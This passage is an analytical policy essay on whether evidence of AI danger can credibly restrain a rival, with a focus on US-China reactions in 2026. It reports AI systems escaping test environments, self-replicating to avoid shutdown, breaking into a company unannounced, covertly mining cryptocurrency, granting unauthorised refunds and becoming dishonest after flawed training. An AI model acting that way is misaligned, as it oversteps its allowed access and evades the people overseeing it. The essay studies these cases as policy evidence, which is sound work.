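If the leader would send a warning in any case (*f* = 1), the warning doesn't change the rival's belief. The rival takes care only if its belief is above about 0.22, so it has to think that *f* is below about 0.39. Its belief reaches 0.4 only if it thinks *f* is at most one in six.

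Even an honest leader has trouble being believed, because the rival must consider whether a dishonest leader would have sent the same warning. If the rival believed every warning, a leader that cared only about winning would always send one, and *f* would rise to 1. A warning can persuade the rival only if something prevents the leader from sending false ones or makes them unattractive to send.

### Warnings that cost nothing

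Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the recipient can't check it. An American official who told a Chinese counterpart that the newest models were dangerous, but offered no data, would be engaging in cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) modelled a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. They found that the sender can convey only a rough category, and that the receiver learns more when the two want similar things. According to the lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, the sender can reveal everything if their interests are identical, and the receiver learns nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed.

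A simple version of the model shows why a rival would distrust a precise warning but could believe a rough one. Suppose the danger is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The rival wants its caution to match the danger, while the leader wants the rival's caution to be 0.1 higher than that. If the rival believed exact figures, the leader would add 0.1 to each of them. But the leader can credibly report whether the danger is above or below 0.3. After "low" the rival assumes 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and after "high" it assumes 0.65. A leader that knows the danger is 0.2 wants the rival's caution to be 0.3, so it truthfully reports "low", because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. If the leader wanted at least 0.25 of extra caution, no report would be credible.

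The interests of the United States and China partly overlap. Both would suffer if an AI escaped human control, but each would also like the other to develop AI more slowly. How far their interests diverge over a particular warning depends on what it would lead the rival to do. If a warning only prompts a laboratory to spend an afternoon checking its network isolation, it barely helps the leader in the race, so the leader has little reason to invent it. Without evidence, the rival would find it much harder to believe a warning that would justify a six-month pause.

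### Evidence the rival can check

The rival can learn far more if the leader can withhold information but can't lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller truthfully says it contains at least six, a buyer should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. Buyers assume the worst about anything the seller leaves out, so the seller does best by revealing everything. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar conclusion about a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them.

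A leader that wants its rival to worry is in the position of a seller that wants a buyer to think well of its goods. Suppose it reports that a model deceived its testers in at least six of 100 trials, and the rival can check this. The rival should assume that the number was exactly six, because the leader would have reported a higher number if it could. This scepticism gives the leader a reason to hand over the full results.

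However, the argument assumes that the recipient knows what evidence the sender has. Milgrom's result requires a buyer who can detect any withholding, and Beijing doesn't know how many tests American laboratories have run. A laboratory could run 50 experiments and report only the one with a frightening result, without saying anything false. Grossman's seller stays silent only when the product is poor, whereas governments keep secrets for many reasons. When OpenAI redacted parts of METR's findings on the Hugging Face breach, a Chinese reader couldn't tell whether the missing passages would have made the danger look larger or smaller.

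The warning must also be easy to check. Grossman notes that a doctor would need to give a patient years of medical training to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers. Many misalignment findings are similarly hard to check because people dispute what the model's behaviour means. When buyers can't check a quality, Grossman's solution is a warranty on something they can observe, such as whether a car breaks down. A leader could similarly attach a forecast to its warning, for example that the rival's next model will start cheating on a certain kind of test. If the forecast proved wrong, the rival would trust the next warning less.

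*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a scale. Most AI warnings probably fall between them. A government or company could falsify a technical report, but it would risk exposure by its own staff, competitors or anyone who repeated the experiment.

### Signals that cost something

A message can also convince because the sender has to give something up to send it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a government to show that it means what it says. It can sink costs, for instance by paying to mobilise troops, or tie its hands with a public commitment that would be damaging to break. In Fearon's model, governments that use either method never bluff, though he acknowledged that this logic doesn't seem to work in every real case.

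In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI. Public promises to test models would tie a government's hands, while money spent on test facilities would be a sunk cost. Long-term monitoring of AI chips would be an instalment cost, which the sender pays later. Investment in models that are easier to interpret would be a reducible cost, which the sender pays at once but can offset over time. In the experiments reported in Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, all four methods improved credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low.

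A leader can prove that its warning is sincere by making a sacrifice large enough to put off a liar but not an honest leader. Suppose the leader values winning at 100, loses 300 in a disaster, and gains any chance of winning that the rival gives up. A false warning that worked would raise the leader's chance of winning by 0.2, so it would be worth 20. A true one would also cut the probability of disaster from 0.4 to 0.1, which is worth another 90. A leader that sacrifices between 20 and 110 to back up its warning therefore shows that it believes the danger is real. If winning were worth 500, a false warning would be worth 100, so the leader would have to sacrifice more than 100 to prove its sincerity.

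*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the related problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The country might gain so much by breaking such a promise that ordinary damage to its reputation wouldn't deter it. Its intentions can also change, because new people take office and because power may change those who hold it. Changing intentions matter less for a warning than for a promise, since a real danger remains when a new president takes office.

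### Demonstrations the rival can repeat

A rival that can rerun an experiment doesn't have to trust the leader's account of it. The leader can make rerunning easier by using an open-weight model, ideally a Chinese one, so that the result doesn't depend on a private American system. Suppose the leader would always send a warning, true or false, but a rerun exposes a false one with probability *d*. A false warning then goes undetected with probability 1 − *d*, which replaces *f* in the formula. The rerun has to expose about 61% of false warnings before the rival takes care, and 83% before its belief reaches 0.4. If real dangers also fail to show up in 30% of reruns, the 61% rises to about 73%.

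A rival can't repeat a demonstration if none of its models is capable enough to show the danger. Deception that appears only in the most advanced American system may not appear in a Chinese model until months later, when the warning has lost much of its value. A demonstration on an older or weaker model is easier to repeat, but it leaves more doubt about whether the stronger model would behave the same way. The leader also has to give the rival the test so that the rival can run it.

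### Findings by Chinese researchers

Chinese researchers already produce evidence of danger, which nobody can suspect them of inventing to help the United States win. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Western researchers had described the effect in 2025.

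Liu and colleagues trained four open-weight models, three of them Chinese, on answers with errors in mathematics, programming or medicine. To measure dishonesty, they checked whether a model under pressure contradicted a belief it had stated in reply to a neutral question. The training made all four models more dishonest, and subtle errors often did as much harm as severe ones.

They then mixed wrong medical answers into clean training data. Even when wrong answers made up only 1% of the mixture, dishonesty rose about 30 percentage points above the original model's level in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and about 24 points in ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. Reducing the share from 50% to 1% lowered dishonesty only modestly. The experiment used deliberately flawed data, and the researchers caution that other methods, such as large-scale training on human feedback, may produce misalignment differently.

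The same report ran identical tests on American and Chinese models. In one, 11 models worked as agents that used stored records of past successes to guide later decisions. In customer service tasks, this led to behaviour such as offering unauthorised refunds. The rate of unsafe responses rose from 10% or less to at least 90% for ten of the models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and all seven Chinese ones, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at zero. The percentages are rough because the experiment had only 40 cases across four fields, but a Chinese official could not dismiss the result as a problem with American AI alone.

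Some Chinese researchers have been more alarmed by AI self-replication than American companies have. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), from Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that systems built on one Meta model and one Alibaba model could copy themselves without human help. A later Fudan paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), found the same ability in 11 of 32 systems. The Fudan researchers used the same test protocol as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had concluded that the risk from their own models was minimal.

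A harder test by Liu and colleagues gave more modest results. They told agents to keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shut down copies of it. Only two of 21 model versions succeeded in at least half of their attempts to set up a separate copy that the process couldn't reach. Because the agents were following instructions, the test measured ability more than any wish to survive.

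Some of this work involves Chinese developers directly. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, ran the biological and chemical tests for the first edition of the Shanghai report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Its staff also worked with staff of Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models, to write the guide *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026). An American demonstration would therefore reach people in China who could check it.

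Local findings also make foreign warnings more effective, because they raise the rival's initial belief. A rival that is already close to worrying needs little trust in the sender to be persuaded. If Chinese research raised that initial belief from 0.1 to 0.2, an American warning would persuade the rival to take care as long as *f* was below about 0.87, instead of 0.39.

### Tests by outsiders

An independent tester has less to gain from exaggeration than the company or government whose model it examines. Warnings from several testers can also be more convincing than a warning from one. For example, a rival might think there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that each tester would always warn of a real danger but would also raise a false alarm half the time when there is none. One warning would raise the rival's estimate to 18%, and warnings from two testers whose errors are independent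 would raise it to 31%. If the second tester merely repeats the first one's conclusion, the estimate stays at 18%.

Beijing may not regard American testers as independent, though. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power, although DeepMind was a private company. Readers who see companies that way could easily extend the suspicion to METR, an American organisation whose investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, and perhaps to Britain's AI Security Institute, which belongs to an American ally. A tester that both governments trusted would solve this problem, but it would need access to the leader's systems, which the leader may refuse for security reasons.

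### Embarrassing admissions

People tend to believe a confession because it hurts the person who makes it. OpenAI reported that its own models broke into another company and that its staff missed early signs of trouble. If it had wanted to invent a frightening story for Chinese readers, it could have chosen one less damaging to itself. *Let It Flow* (2025) contains a similar admission from a Chinese team that trained an agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, and the team also found that computing power meant for training had been used to mine cryptocurrency without permission. The developers acknowledged that this exposed them to legal and reputational harm.

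An admission is less convincing if the facts were coming out anyway. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole matter quiet. An admission can also advertise a model's abilities, since a model that breaks into a well-defended company is evidently powerful. And an official who passed on OpenAI's admission would lose almost nothing, because the embarrassment falls on OpenAI, while the government may benefit if China slows down. An admission about a government's own system, such as a military model that ignored its orders, would be more convincing but much harder to get approved.

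### The leader's own conduct

A leader that slows down after discovering a danger gives up some of the advantage it would gain from a false warning. Slowing down is therefore one of the strongest signals it can send, but rivals have trouble observing it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests judging a signal by how hard it is to fake. A public promise to pause is weak by that standard, because a laboratory could keep training a model in private. A delayed product release is easier to see, but the product might simply not be ready.

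The United States currently shows little restraint. In September 2026, President Trump resisted calls for stronger regulation, claiming that it could let China overtake the United States (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). In November, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some "bad elements", and that he opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Prokerala, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). President Xi called for the technology to remain under human control (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026).

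Washington's refusal to slow down can make American warnings less convincing, because officials who believed the warnings would be expected to act on them. How much less convincing depends on why the leader is racing. Suppose a warning has raised the rival's belief that the danger is real to 0.4. Suppose also that the leader would certainly keep racing if it knew the danger was imaginary, but would do so only half the time if it knew the danger was real. Seeing the leader race then lowers the rival's belief to 0.25, still just above the threshold for taking care. If the leader would race in either case because it feared losing to China, the rival learns nothing about the danger from seeing it race. Trump's own explanation for resisting regulation suggests this motive. Even then, American racing would weaken China's incentive to take care.

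Washington's opposition to regulation could make some of its warnings more credible, because it has no domestic reason to exaggerate dangers and a serious warning would help its critics at home. The Chinese government might reasonably pay more attention to an incident report from Washington than to one from a government campaigning for strict rules. It would still have to consider whether the aim was to slow China down.

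### Safety as a pretext

That suspicion has a basis in American proposals. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, but he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on chip sales. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook", ABC News reports. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen came days after the United States moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). China's stated position is that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

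The complaint is partly about motive, and a bad motive doesn't make a finding false. Amodei could be right about the danger and also want China to fall behind. But if a warning comes with a demand that would benefit the sender, the recipient has good reason to assume a higher *f*. Washington could reduce this problem by sending evidence without asking for anything in return and keeping it separate from arguments for export controls. A report would be even easier to believe if a Chinese laboratory could act on it without losing much time.

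Some kinds of exchange don't raise this suspicion. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), says losing control of AI agents is one of the risks the two countries share, and suggests that they agree on which incidents require notification. An agreed list would make warnings more credible, because the leader could no longer choose to report only the events that suited it. If an unreported incident on the list later came to light, the rival would also know that the leader had withheld it.

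## What has China done after seeing evidence of danger from American laboratories?

Two disclosures in 2026 showed China what American AI could do and how it could go wrong. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos could find serious flaws in software, a dangerous-capability result. In July, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an incident report. If capability results mainly show a rival what is worth having, Chinese laboratories should have rushed to build the same ability after the Mythos announcement, and if incidents mainly frighten people, the breach should have led to new precautions. After each disclosure, Chinese companies and officials made some effort to gain such abilities and took some precautions, but few of these actions clearly resulted from either disclosure.

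### What Anthropic disclosed about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions from a newsletter on Chinese technology, the company said that some of the model's hacking abilities came from general improvements and not from deliberate training. Mythos had found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used library for handling video and audio. It had also got out of a restricted test environment and onto the open internet, so the announcement was not purely a capability result. (Mythos at least emailed one of Anthropic's researchers, as ChinaTalk later pointed out, whereas OpenAI's agents told nobody.)

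Anthropic gave companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft limited access to Mythos for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing, but did not put the model on general sale. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* puts the number with access at 40 organisations, all in the United States and Britain. Anthropic withheld the details of the flaws Mythos had found because most were still unpatched.

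This is close to a real case of sharing evidence of a danger while withholding the remedy. Everyone learned that common software contained many undiscovered flaws, but only the members of Glasswing could use Mythos to find and fix them.

### How Chinese specialists took the news

Few of the Chinese commentators whom ChinaTalk translated doubted Anthropic's claims about what Mythos could do, even though the company is known in China for its hostility to the country's AI industry. The claims may have been more believable because Anthropic was giving up sales of its best model, at least for a while.

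They were more willing to doubt Anthropic's motives. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, imagined the company collecting "protection money" from companies that shared its values. The technology blog Cyber Zen Heart saw both real concern about safety and a way to advertise a model that costs about two-thirds more to use than its predecessor. One anonymous security researcher joked that half the people in internet security should jump into a river. The researcher approved of letting large companies check their own systems first, because Mythos would let people with little skill carry out attacks that used to take experts months.

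China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC objected to the exclusion. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals run much of the software in which Mythos had found flaws, but their suppliers received neither the details nor the fixes. The analysts concluded that China would have to find and patch the flaws itself and would stay exposed for longer. They probably overstated the delay for open-source software, since anyone can install a fix once its maintainers publish it, but Chinese users would still get the fix later than a company that had helped to write it.

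Founder Park also concluded that if the best models are no longer sold publicly, weaker laboratories can't train their own models on the outputs of the best ones, and will struggle even to learn how they work. A Chinese developer that accepted this argument would have had another reason to build the ability at home, even if it had no wish to attack anyone.

### What Chinese officials feared

The Chinese government said little in public at first. In April, the New York Times, as quoted by ASIS International, reported that neither Beijing nor Moscow had made a major statement about Mythos. By contrast, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency told operators of critical infrastructure to have their boards reassess the threat, according to *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Geopolitechs article by a participant in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts.

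On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited Mythos as an example of why AI risk had become a global issue. By September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had warned more bluntly in a government outlet that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that officials privately saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and resented Anthropic's refusal to let China use it even for ordinary work.

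These officials seem to have feared the United States more than they feared AI. Most of what officials are known to have said about Mythos concerns the threat of American intelligence using it against targets such as Chinese power grids, not the risk that it will escape human control. Fear of losing control of AI is a reason to want every country to slow down, but fear of an American attack is a reason to want a Chinese Mythos, which could find the same flaws first. A warning about AI can therefore make winning the AI race seem more valuable.

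### Did China try to match it?

Chinese models improved quickly after April. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and it matched models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). However, Opus 4.8 was weaker than Mythos, and the comparison was about agents' work in general. On 14 August Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said it rivalled Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in cyber defence.

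GLM-5.3 was probably not that close to the best American models in hacking overall. Lee and Barry estimate a lag of six to seven months. Counted back from August, that puts GLM-5.3 at the level of closed models from early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The dates also make GLM-5.2 poor evidence of imitation. Z.AI released it only ten weeks after the Mythos announcement, and had probably started work on it well before. Some Chinese models were already about as good as American ones at ordinary programming. In May, Geopolitechs reported that the best American models scored 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the best Chinese models scored 78.8%. A laboratory already improving its models' programming would also have made them better at hacking, as Anthropic said had happened with Mythos.

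GLM-5.3 is a better candidate, because Z.AI had four months to respond and compared the model with Mythos. The company's announcement was also unusually cautious. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. These included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed it was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying an open release.

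Z.AI thus copied Anthropic's caution as well as its capability, but only briefly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the two-week delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Once Z.AI released the weights, anyone could modify the model and remove the safeguards. The delay gave vetted security partners time to evaluate the model, but it also signalled to customers that the model was powerful. Cyber Zen Heart had said much the same of Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos.

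In October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as described in EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The proposal would ban exports of tools that generate malicious code and restrict exports of those that look for vulnerabilities. In June the Trump administration had used export controls to block distribution of Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). China may have been copying that policy, or it may have had similar worries about criminals and terrorists.

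The motive is uncertain because export controls can also protect a country's technological advantage. In July, the press was reporting that restrictions on foreign access to Chinese models might be coming. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that month that it was unclear whether the idea came from concern about misaligned AI or from fear of losing know-how. Export controls also do not stop a Chinese laboratory from building a more dangerous model for use at home.

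### Reactions to the Hugging Face breach

The first Chinese coverage of the breach emphasised that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to help analyse the attack after American models' safeguards made them refuse much of the work. Hugging Face's staff contained the intrusion themselves and then used GLM-5.2 to work out what had happened, as EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) explains, but Xinhua, the state news agency, reported on 23 July that the model had saved the day. The Global Times carried a similar story the same day. Its experts concluded that openness and cooperation could solve global AI risks and that blocking technology could not, according to Chen, Tao and Chen (2026), in *Chinese oepn-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*.

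This lesson conflicts with some kinds of caution. Someone who accepted it would want China to keep releasing powerful models for anyone to download, including models good enough at hacking to help either victims of cyberattacks or attackers.

Later coverage was more serious. OpenAI and METR published Chinese translations of their reports on the breach, and the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, drew heavily on them in an article on 29 August, three days after the English versions came out. The article discussed how to detect an unauthorised attack by AI agents and how to stop groups of agents from making each other more dangerous, but it mentioned no policy measures. ChinaTalk thought it remarkable that a state newspaper gave such prominence to an event that had little to do with China.

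Chinese security specialists called for tighter controls on AI agents, but also for more Chinese agents. Huang Wenhong, who works at a research institute under the industry ministry, recommended monitoring everything an agent does, cutting it off automatically when it misbehaves and treating it as a possible insider threat. A co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360 was most struck by the agents' persistence, because a human hacker gets tired after a few hundred failures and an agent doesn't. He wanted hard limits on agents' running time, computing power, permissions and network access, and stricter disclosure of AI security incidents. Both also wanted more AI in defence, and the co-founder wanted companies to run models they control themselves.

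The clearest official response is a public warning from the Ministry of State Security, which the newsletter Sinocism published in translation. The ministry describes the escape and the attack, tells readers that their phones and computers could be the next target, and calls for serious thought about AI safety. It got some details wrong, perhaps because it relied on early accounts. It says that OpenAI's testers turned to the Chinese model, when in fact the victim did, and it describes a single model, whereas METR found about 700 agents. These mistakes don't undermine the central warning, but a laboratory that relied on this version would learn nothing about how agents had influenced one another.

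Little beyond that warning is on the public record. No published Chinese regulation or laboratory testing procedure appears to cite the breach as its reason. At the end of August, ChinaTalk judged that Beijing understood the threat but didn't yet feel much urgency.

Several steps in the following months could have been responses. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered a warning from the AI regulator about loss of control in early September, then a new version of the national AI safety framework. In October it reported that ByteDance had a new safety department, that DeepSeek was working to reduce reward hacking by agents, and that Moonshot, another Chinese company, had curbed offensive hacking in its Kimi models. DeepSeek's work looks most like a response, because OpenAI had identified reward hacking as one of the causes. But reward hacking is a common problem, and laboratories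 were already studying it before July.

A third version of the national framework was due in September 2026 anyway, since the Cyberspace Administration of China oversaw the first in September 2024 and released the second in September 2025. The 2024 version already included a scenario in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. In May 2026, two months before the breach, the regulator had also told developers, in joint guidelines, to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents.

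President Xi's best-known statement on the subject came too early to be a response to OpenAI's admission. On 17 July (the date in Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3*, 2026), Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and called for AI to remain under human control. Arcesati believes this was Xi's first reference to a loss of control specific to AI. Hugging Face had announced the attack only the day before, without knowing whose models were responsible.

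### Imitation and caution compared

In China, both competition and caution followed the Mythos capability result, and both followed the breach. After the Mythos announcement, Z.AI built a model that it compared with Mythos, but delayed its release, and the think tank CICIR called for joint governance. After the breach, specialists recommended tighter control of agents, while state media used the event to promote Chinese models.

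Chinese reactions to the two disclosures differed. Officials took Mythos as a sign of American strength and mainly asked how to protect Chinese systems from it. Much of the Chinese press treated the breach as an American failure that a Chinese model had helped to clear up. Neither interpretation gives a Chinese laboratory a reason to slow its own research. The one documented delay was at Z.AI, which postponed the release of a finished model by two weeks but did not delay development of the next one.

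Evidence from a Chinese model might be more persuasive than evidence from American laboratories. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported. Moonshot later curbed offensive hacking, perhaps as much because of this embarrassment as because of anything that happened at OpenAI. In the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests that officials thought the safety of the most advanced models was a distant problem when Chinese models lagged well behind, and gradually took it more seriously as their own models approached the frontier. On this view, Beijing would have become more careful in 2026 even if Anthropic and OpenAI had published nothing.

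### Why did talks with Washington restart?

At their Beijing summit in mid-May, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, the first since a single meeting in Geneva in May 2024. By September they had agreed on the incident channel. Observers disagree about why they agreed.

Geopolitechs thinks alarm over Mythos was an important reason. It compares the announcement to the Chernobyl nuclear accident, which led to international rules on reporting such accidents. If China soon had similar models, criminals and terrorists could get them from either country, and neither government could prevent that alone. A week before the summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) likewise argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that Mythos had made a dialogue timely.

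However, the mechanism Geopolitechs describes works mainly through Washington. The Trump administration had shown little interest in AI safety talks for most of the previous year, but on 24 April an American Treasury official said that AI would be on the summit's agenda. Prominent Chinese figures had been asking for talks before Mythos became public. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that in January Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a revival of the official dialogue, and that in February the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. The announcement may therefore have done more to persuade the United States to talk than to persuade China.

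Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, gives a less hopeful explanation in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations. He argues that Beijing wants AI talks because it hopes to obtain technology that would help it catch up. His main evidence is the 2024 meeting in Geneva, to which the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

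Geopolitechs gives a similar account of that meeting, so the behaviour isn't much in dispute. Its later article, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, offers a different interpretation: China's foreign ministry led the delegation through its North America department, with technical agencies in support, because Beijing saw AI talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once been. A government with that aim would be glad to hold meetings but might not care much what they achieved.

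McGuire recommends a narrow dialogue on safety and much tighter chip controls, which could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. McGuire argues that Beijing would then be more willing to accept limits, because it would see American AI as a profound threat and could no longer expect to catch up. If that is right, results like Mythos should make China more willing to negotiate, but so far they seem to have made it more eager to build its own models. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues instead that talks on controlling AI won't be credible until Beijing has comparable capabilities, as happened with the Soviet Union and nuclear weapons.

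McGuire also considers waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, but rejects this as a gamble on disaster. That 1962 confrontation over Soviet missiles brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and nine months later they signed their first agreements on crisis communication and nuclear testing. The Hugging Face breach was far too small to prompt similar agreements, and it harmed a company rather than a state.

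Chinese scholars had proposed something like the incident channel before the breach. On 12 May Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called for a way to communicate about AI incidents, partly because one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Two days later Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed incident reporting among the areas where the two countries could cooperate. The two governments agreed on the channel two months after the breach, which may have helped the idea along.

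### Why the causes are hard to separate

So much else happened between the United States and China in 2026 that nearly every Chinese action has several possible explanations:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January–February | Chinese experts call for renewed talks on AI |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 23 April | Washington accuses China of copying American models on an industrial scale |
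| 13–15 May | Trump and Xi agree to an AI dialogue |
| May | China issues guidelines for AI agents |
| June | Washington blocks distribution of Mythos 5 and Fable 5; Z.AI releases GLM-5.2 |
| 17 July | Xi calls for AI to stay under human control |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its models attacked Hugging Face |
| August | Z.AI announces GLM-5.3; Kimi K3 evades British test restrictions |
| September | China updates its safety framework; the two countries agree on the incident channel |
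| October | China proposes export controls on AI hacking tools |

Summits give both governments a reason to announce cooperation, whatever they think of the danger. Xi was due in the United States on 24 September, and The Next Web reports that Chinese officials wanted a friendly tone beforehand. Statements from August and September may therefore reflect diplomatic timing more than fear of AI.

A Chinese laboratory that wanted to match Mythos might have been reacting to what the model could do, or to the discovery in June that Washington could cut off access to it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports an accusation by the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios that foreign companies send American models millions of questions and train their own models on the answers. To the extent that this happened, Chinese progress came partly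 from using American models directly, and the announcements about danger contributed little.

An expert interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that AI safety had already risen on Beijing's agenda by April, although leaders hadn't made up their minds about it. On 8 July, two weeks before OpenAI's admission, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts expected tighter rules on open models as the gap with American ones closed.

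Both the Mythos announcement and the breach may have influenced Z.AI's decision to delay GLM-5.3, which came four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos and about three weeks after OpenAI's admission. Z.AI said the model was too good at hacking to release immediately, a reason that resembles Anthropic's. But Z.AI had an obvious second reason to be careful, since AI agents had just broken into Hugging Face and its own model had helped investigate.

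### What would tell the explanations apart

To show that the Mythos announcement caused imitation, researchers would need to find that Chinese models' hacking scores rose faster after April than their scores in other subjects. If all the scores rose at similar rates, general progress would be the simpler explanation. Records of when a laboratory assigned staff and computing power to hacking would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

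OpenAI's report identified some unusual causes of the breach, which makes it easier to recognise a Chinese response to it. If Chinese laboratories began, soon after 26 August, to remove unsolvable tasks from their tests or train agents to distrust instructions from other agents, the report would be a likely reason. A general promise to improve safety would be weak evidence of the report's influence, because a laboratory could make one for many reasons.

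Beijing's motives for talking are harder to observe. Its agreement to meet is weak evidence, because a government would agree whether it feared AI or wanted technology to close the gap. Suppose an observer thinks the two motives are equally likely, and that China would accept talks with 95% probability if it feared AI and 90% if it wanted technology. China's acceptance would then raise the observer's estimate that it feared AI from 50% to only about 51%.

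A Chinese report of a serious incident in one of its own laboratories would be much stronger evidence that the government is alarmed, because the report would be embarrassing and wouldn't bring China any chips. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an alarmed government would send such a report with probability 0.3 and a government that only wanted to catch up would send one with probability 0.05. A single report would then raise an observer's belief that the government is alarmed from 50% to 86%. Silence would lower it only to 42%, since even an alarmed government might have no incident to report or might prefer to keep one secret. The incident channel gives Washington a place to look for this evidence.

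Chip controls, which Washington tightened again in November, provide another test of Beijing's motives. If Beijing wants talks mainly to get the controls lifted, it would probably lose interest when Washington refuses, or keep bringing them up as it did in 2024. If it is worried about the danger, it would probably send technical experts and keep discussing incidents even as the chip dispute gets worse.

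## What happened when Cold War rivals shared warnings and safeguards?

China's actions in 2026 have too many possible causes to show whether evidence of danger restrains a rival. Cold War cases are older, and enough archives are open to compare what a government disclosed with what its rival did next. The United States told the Soviet Union about a new lock for nuclear weapons but refused to give the lock to Pakistan. American and Soviet scientists exchanged calculations of how a nuclear war would change the climate. Governments promised to report accidents to each other. An American deception about nerve gas may have encouraged Moscow to develop a worse gas.

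### Locks for nuclear weapons

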